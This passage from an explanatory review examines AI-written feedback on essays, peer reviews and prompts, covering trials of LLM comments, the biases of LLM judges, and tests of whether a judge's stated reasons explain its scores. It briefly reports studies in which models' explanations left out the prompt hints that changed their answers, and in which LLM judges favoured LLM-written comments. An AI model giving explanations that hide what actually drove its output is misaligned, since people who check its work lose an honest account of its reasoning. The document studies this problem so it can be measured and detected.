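| More specific and actionable | 94% | 100% |
| More helpful to the student | 92% | 100% |

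These percentages probably reflect the judge's preferences more than the comments' quality. Three of the researchers judged 12 of the pairs, and the average kappa between their verdicts and o4-mini's was only 0.14. On the last two questions, it was 0. A judge that always chooses the AI comment gets a kappa of 0 whatever people choose, so a kappa of 0 doesn't show how often people preferred the human commentary. Jordan and colleagues conclude that LLM judges favour comments written by LLMs. The comparison was also unfair to the human writers, whose commentaries explain the scores of sample essays rather than advise a student on a revision.

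### What people did with the comments

It is much easier to measure whether people like a comment than whether it improves their work. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, analysed 2,988 cases in which Estonian students got AI comments on an essay and then assessed the comments. The students found the comments helpful more often than not. About a tenth thought the AI unhelpful, and this view became more common towards the end of the semester. This is useful evidence about the students' patience with AI feedback, but it doesn't show whether their essays improved.

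Measuring improvement requires a comparison group. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises two trials that had one. In the first, a 2024 trial by Meyer and colleagues with 459 German secondary pupils, comments from GPT-3.5 improved revisions and motivation. In the second, a 2025 trial with 150 Chinese university students, those who used ChatGPT wrote better than a control group and a group that used older feedback software. But a 2024 comparison on 200 school essays found that trained people gave better feedback than ChatGPT on four of five criteria.

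Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, ran a harder test, comparing AI-assisted feedback with ordinary human feedback. In the trial, 354 students in an American economics course each wrote and revised two essays. For one essay, a teaching assistant commented unaided. For the other, the teaching assistant received an AI-suggested comment for every rubric item and could use, edit or ignore it. Students were randomly assigned to get the AI-assisted feedback on their first or second essay.

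| Average | With AI suggestions | Assistants alone |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 47% | 50% |
| Revised draft | 69% | 67% |
| Later knowledge test | 59% | 56% |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |

AI suggestions raised the quality of the revised draft by 5 percentage points, after adjustment for the first draft and other differences. That is about two more rubric items, or half a standard deviation. The assistants spent as long on each essay as before, so the gain came from better or fuller feedback.

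An LLM scored the drafts, using the same procedure that produced the suggestions. If it wrongly marked a rubric item as missing, it could suggest a comment about that item and then give the student a higher score for acting on it. Lu and colleagues had an expert check 60 essays, and the LLM's judgments matched 84.6% of the expert's. This supports the scores in general but doesn't rule out a bias towards drafts that follow the LLM's own suggestions. Blind human marking of the revised drafts would show whether that bias exists.

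The knowledge test showed no significant benefit. Students may have fixed the essay without learning much, but the analysis could also have missed some learning because it adjusted for the quality of the revised draft, which removed any benefit that came from writing a better revision.

The trial also doesn't show what effect unscreened AI comments would have. The assistants overturned 11.3% of the model's judgments on rubric items and often edited its comments. They quoted the relevant sentence so that students knew where to look, cut explanations that students would skip, and replaced several small comments with one about a larger misunderstanding. One student called two products "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI comment asked a general question about the products, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

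### Comments for reviewers at ICLR

The largest trial gave comments to expert reviewers at ICLR, a major AI conference where several researchers review each of thousands of papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) randomly selected half of the 2025 reviews to get feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system looked for vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions already answered in the paper. Only the reviewer and the conference chairs could see its comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

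Of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, 26.6% changed afterwards, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The system skipped some reviews selected for comments, mostly because they were already good. Even if none of those had changed, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22%, so the comments caused many edits.

Reviewers took up only 17.7% of the system's 69,836 suggestions, according to an LLM's count. Among reviewers who edited their reviews at all, those who received fewer suggestions were more likely to use all of them.

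The edits could be substantial. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" When the system flagged that the paper had a table of results for Llama 2-7B, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer had complained that a method covered too few visual tasks. The system generated two example questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. Both edits count as accepted advice, but only the first clearly shows that the reviewer reconsidered the comment.

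Thakkar and colleagues selected 100 reviews whose writers had taken up more than 60% of the AI suggestions. Two researchers compared each review before and after editing, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the edited one 89% of the time. This shows that the advice could improve a review when the writer followed it, but the 89% doesn't apply to all reviews that received AI comments.

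The average change in reviewers' scores didn't differ significantly between the groups with and without comments, and neither did the papers' acceptance rates (32.3% with comments and 30.8% without). These results are consistent with the system's aim of making reviews clearer, because a clearer criticism can deserve the same score.

### Improving AI systems from written feedback

Programs can revise their work from comments too, which makes it possible to test written feedback against scores many times. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used written feedback to improve the prompts of AI systems. Their method repeats four steps:

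1. The system attempts a few tasks with its current prompt.
2. An evaluator returns a score and a text, such as an error message or a list of rubric items that the answer failed.
3. A language model reads the attempts and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
4. The system tries the new prompt on the same tasks and keeps it for further testing only if the score rises.

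Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a training method that adjusts a model's weights using scores alone. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA did better on every task but one of the six, competition mathematics, where it scored 32 and GRPO scored 38. GEPA's average was 54.9, compared with 48.9 for GRPO and 45.2 for the original system. It used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO.

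The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the text, because GRPO changes the model while GEPA changes its instructions. MIPROv2 is a closer match because it also changes the prompt. It averaged 47.8 with Qwen3 8B. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it scored 58.7 and GEPA scored 65.2.

GEPA also depends on scores. It uses written feedback to propose changes to a prompt, and scores to decide which changes to keep. It uses most of its attempts to score candidate prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 attempts per task to learn from.

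*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) better isolates the effect of written feedback. It compares training with written feedback to the same method when the model is told only whether its answer was correct. Written feedback worked better, except in one setting where neither kind improved the model's first answer much. *Feedback Descent* (2025) gives a likely reason. A score or a preference shows that one version is better than another, while a comment also suggests a direction for the next attempt. With only a score, a program has to find that direction by trial and error among the enormous number of possible changes to a long text.

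But the direction must be specific. In *MoMHa* (2026), a program tried to improve an AI system that makes several model calls for each task. The table shows the system's best accuracy on a text-classification task with each of three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 41.0% |
| Scores and a written summary | 34.9% |
| Full record of each attempt | 57.0% |

The summary made the result worse. The researchers think this was because it didn't show which calls had failed, so the program rewrote large parts of the system instead of fixing the faulty part. Similarly, the comment "strengthen your evidence" might lead the writer of draft A to replace good evidence and leave the attendance figure in place.

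*CriticGen* (2026) trained a small model to produce a score, a reason, a suggestion and an improved answer. The model was less successful at improving answers when its training left out either the reasons or the suggestions.

### Comments that are wrong or too general

Comments can also waste the writer's time or make the work worse. In one study that Lu and colleagues cite, students who didn't know the source rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing, but fewer than 20% of their instructors'. In other studies they cite, half of AI mathematics-tutoring dialogues contained mistakes, and 30% of ChatGPT's algebra hints were rejected as poor. Such mistakes can reduce what students learn. Lu and colleagues note that models tend to concentrate on grammar, while experts more often discuss the ideas. These studies tested older models, so current error rates may be lower.

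An error in a comment is easier to detect than an error in a score, but only for someone who knows the subject. The teaching assistants in the economics trial could reject a bad suggestion because they knew the economics. A student who needs help with a concept may not be able to tell when advice about it is wrong.

How well another LLM can screen the comments depends on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges read explanations of why a system had denied a request. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Their scores ranked an explanation whose advice would work above one whose advice would fail only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, one judge reached 97%.

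For draft A, "Would a figure for grades support the claim?" is therefore a better screening question than "Is this a good comment?" The gain may be much smaller for essays, because they rarely have an outcome that a program can verify.

### Does the stated reason explain the score?

A comment can be right about the work and still be unrelated to the score beside it. In the second-language writing study, the standard prompt asked for the score first, so the comment could not have influenced it. When the comment came first, GPT-4o's scores stayed within one point of those from the standard prompt 96% of the time, compared with 81% for Llama 3. Two other changes to Llama 3's prompt had smaller effects.

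When a grader listed more problems, the score tended to be lower, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.47 for the three experts and between −0.23 and −0.56 for the models. Even an honest grader's scores are unlikely to match the number of problems more closely, because one false central claim matters more than five missing commas.

Writing a comment may barely improve the accuracy of a score. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) trained a model to score essays and rewarded it only for accurate scores. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.8043 when the model wrote feedback before the score and 0.8036 when it gave only the score.

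*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) looks at whether graders who give the same score also give the same reasons. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 30 emails written in Chinese by American students. A program measured how similar each model's reasons were to one human rater's, on a scale where 1 means identical.

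| Model | Same score as the human | One point apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For six of the seven models, reasons were slightly more similar on average when the scores were one point apart than when they matched, although one of those six averages rests on a single email. Hua and colleagues conclude the opposite from these figures, which are their own. With so few emails, the safest reading is that matching scores didn't bring noticeably more similar reasons.

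The measure is also weak. Before comparing the texts, the program deleted all Chinese characters, which removed any words quoted from the student's email. It also deleted common English words using a standard list that includes "not", so "coherent" and "not coherent" would look the same.

Judges can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge chose the better answer for its structure and called both factually correct, but the human critic had found historical errors in the weaker one. A student who relied on the judge's comment to revise the weaker answer would reorganise it and keep the errors.

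Wang and colleagues counted the critique as flawed in 26.1% of the pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly and 33.6% of those that Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged correctly. They used a model to check whether the judge's main points matched a human critic's, so a sound criticism that the human hadn't made could count as flawed. Still, some mismatch is to be expected, because a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing.

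A user can start by checking each explanation against its score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a model does this and flags any explanation that contradicts the score, fails to justify it or is too vague. This would catch a 4 out of 10 that comes with only praise, but not a plausible reason that the judge made up afterwards. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which hints in the prompt clearly changed models' answers, but their explanations often left the hints out.

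A stronger test of the judge's stated reason is to edit the work and have it graded again. If the comment attributes draft A's 7 to the attendance figure, the user can correct that figure in one copy, make an unrelated edit of similar size in another, and have the judge grade both. If only the corrected copy scores higher, the stated reason probably affected the score. Each copy needs a new chat, because an earlier score in the prompt can affect the next one. The test also needs several drafts, since a judge that often gives 7s may give another 7 even after a real improvement. Probability-weighted scores could show a change too small to alter the whole-number score.

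A comment that fails this test may still be good advice. The attendance figure doesn't support a claim about grades, whether or not it lowered the draft's mark. But a student appealing against a mark needs the actual reason for it, not just a plausible one.

### Choosing between a comment and a number

Comments are more useful than a number when someone will revise the work and can check the advice. This is especially true of style, where the writer may have good reason to refuse a change. A useful prompt has the judge list a few faults in order of importance, each with a quotation, a reason and a proposed change. Using a separate prompt for each criterion produces more detail, but someone then has to cut the comments down. When the writer is a student, a teacher should check comments on the subject itself, but the student can often judge alone whether a sentence is unclear.

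Some kind of number is necessary when a decision depends on comparing many pieces of work. Such decisions include how to rank systems, which work to flag for a person to check, what marks to award and, in GEPA, which candidate prompts to choose. Reading comments on 10,000 answers at one minute each would take 167 hours, while a program can sort the scores almost instantly.

After a revision, a writer usually needs to know only whether the new draft is better than the old one. A pairwise comparison shows this more directly than two separate scores, as long as the judge sees the drafts in both orders. In *Feedback Descent*, the evaluator compares each new version with the best one so far and explains its choice, and the explanation guides the next revision.
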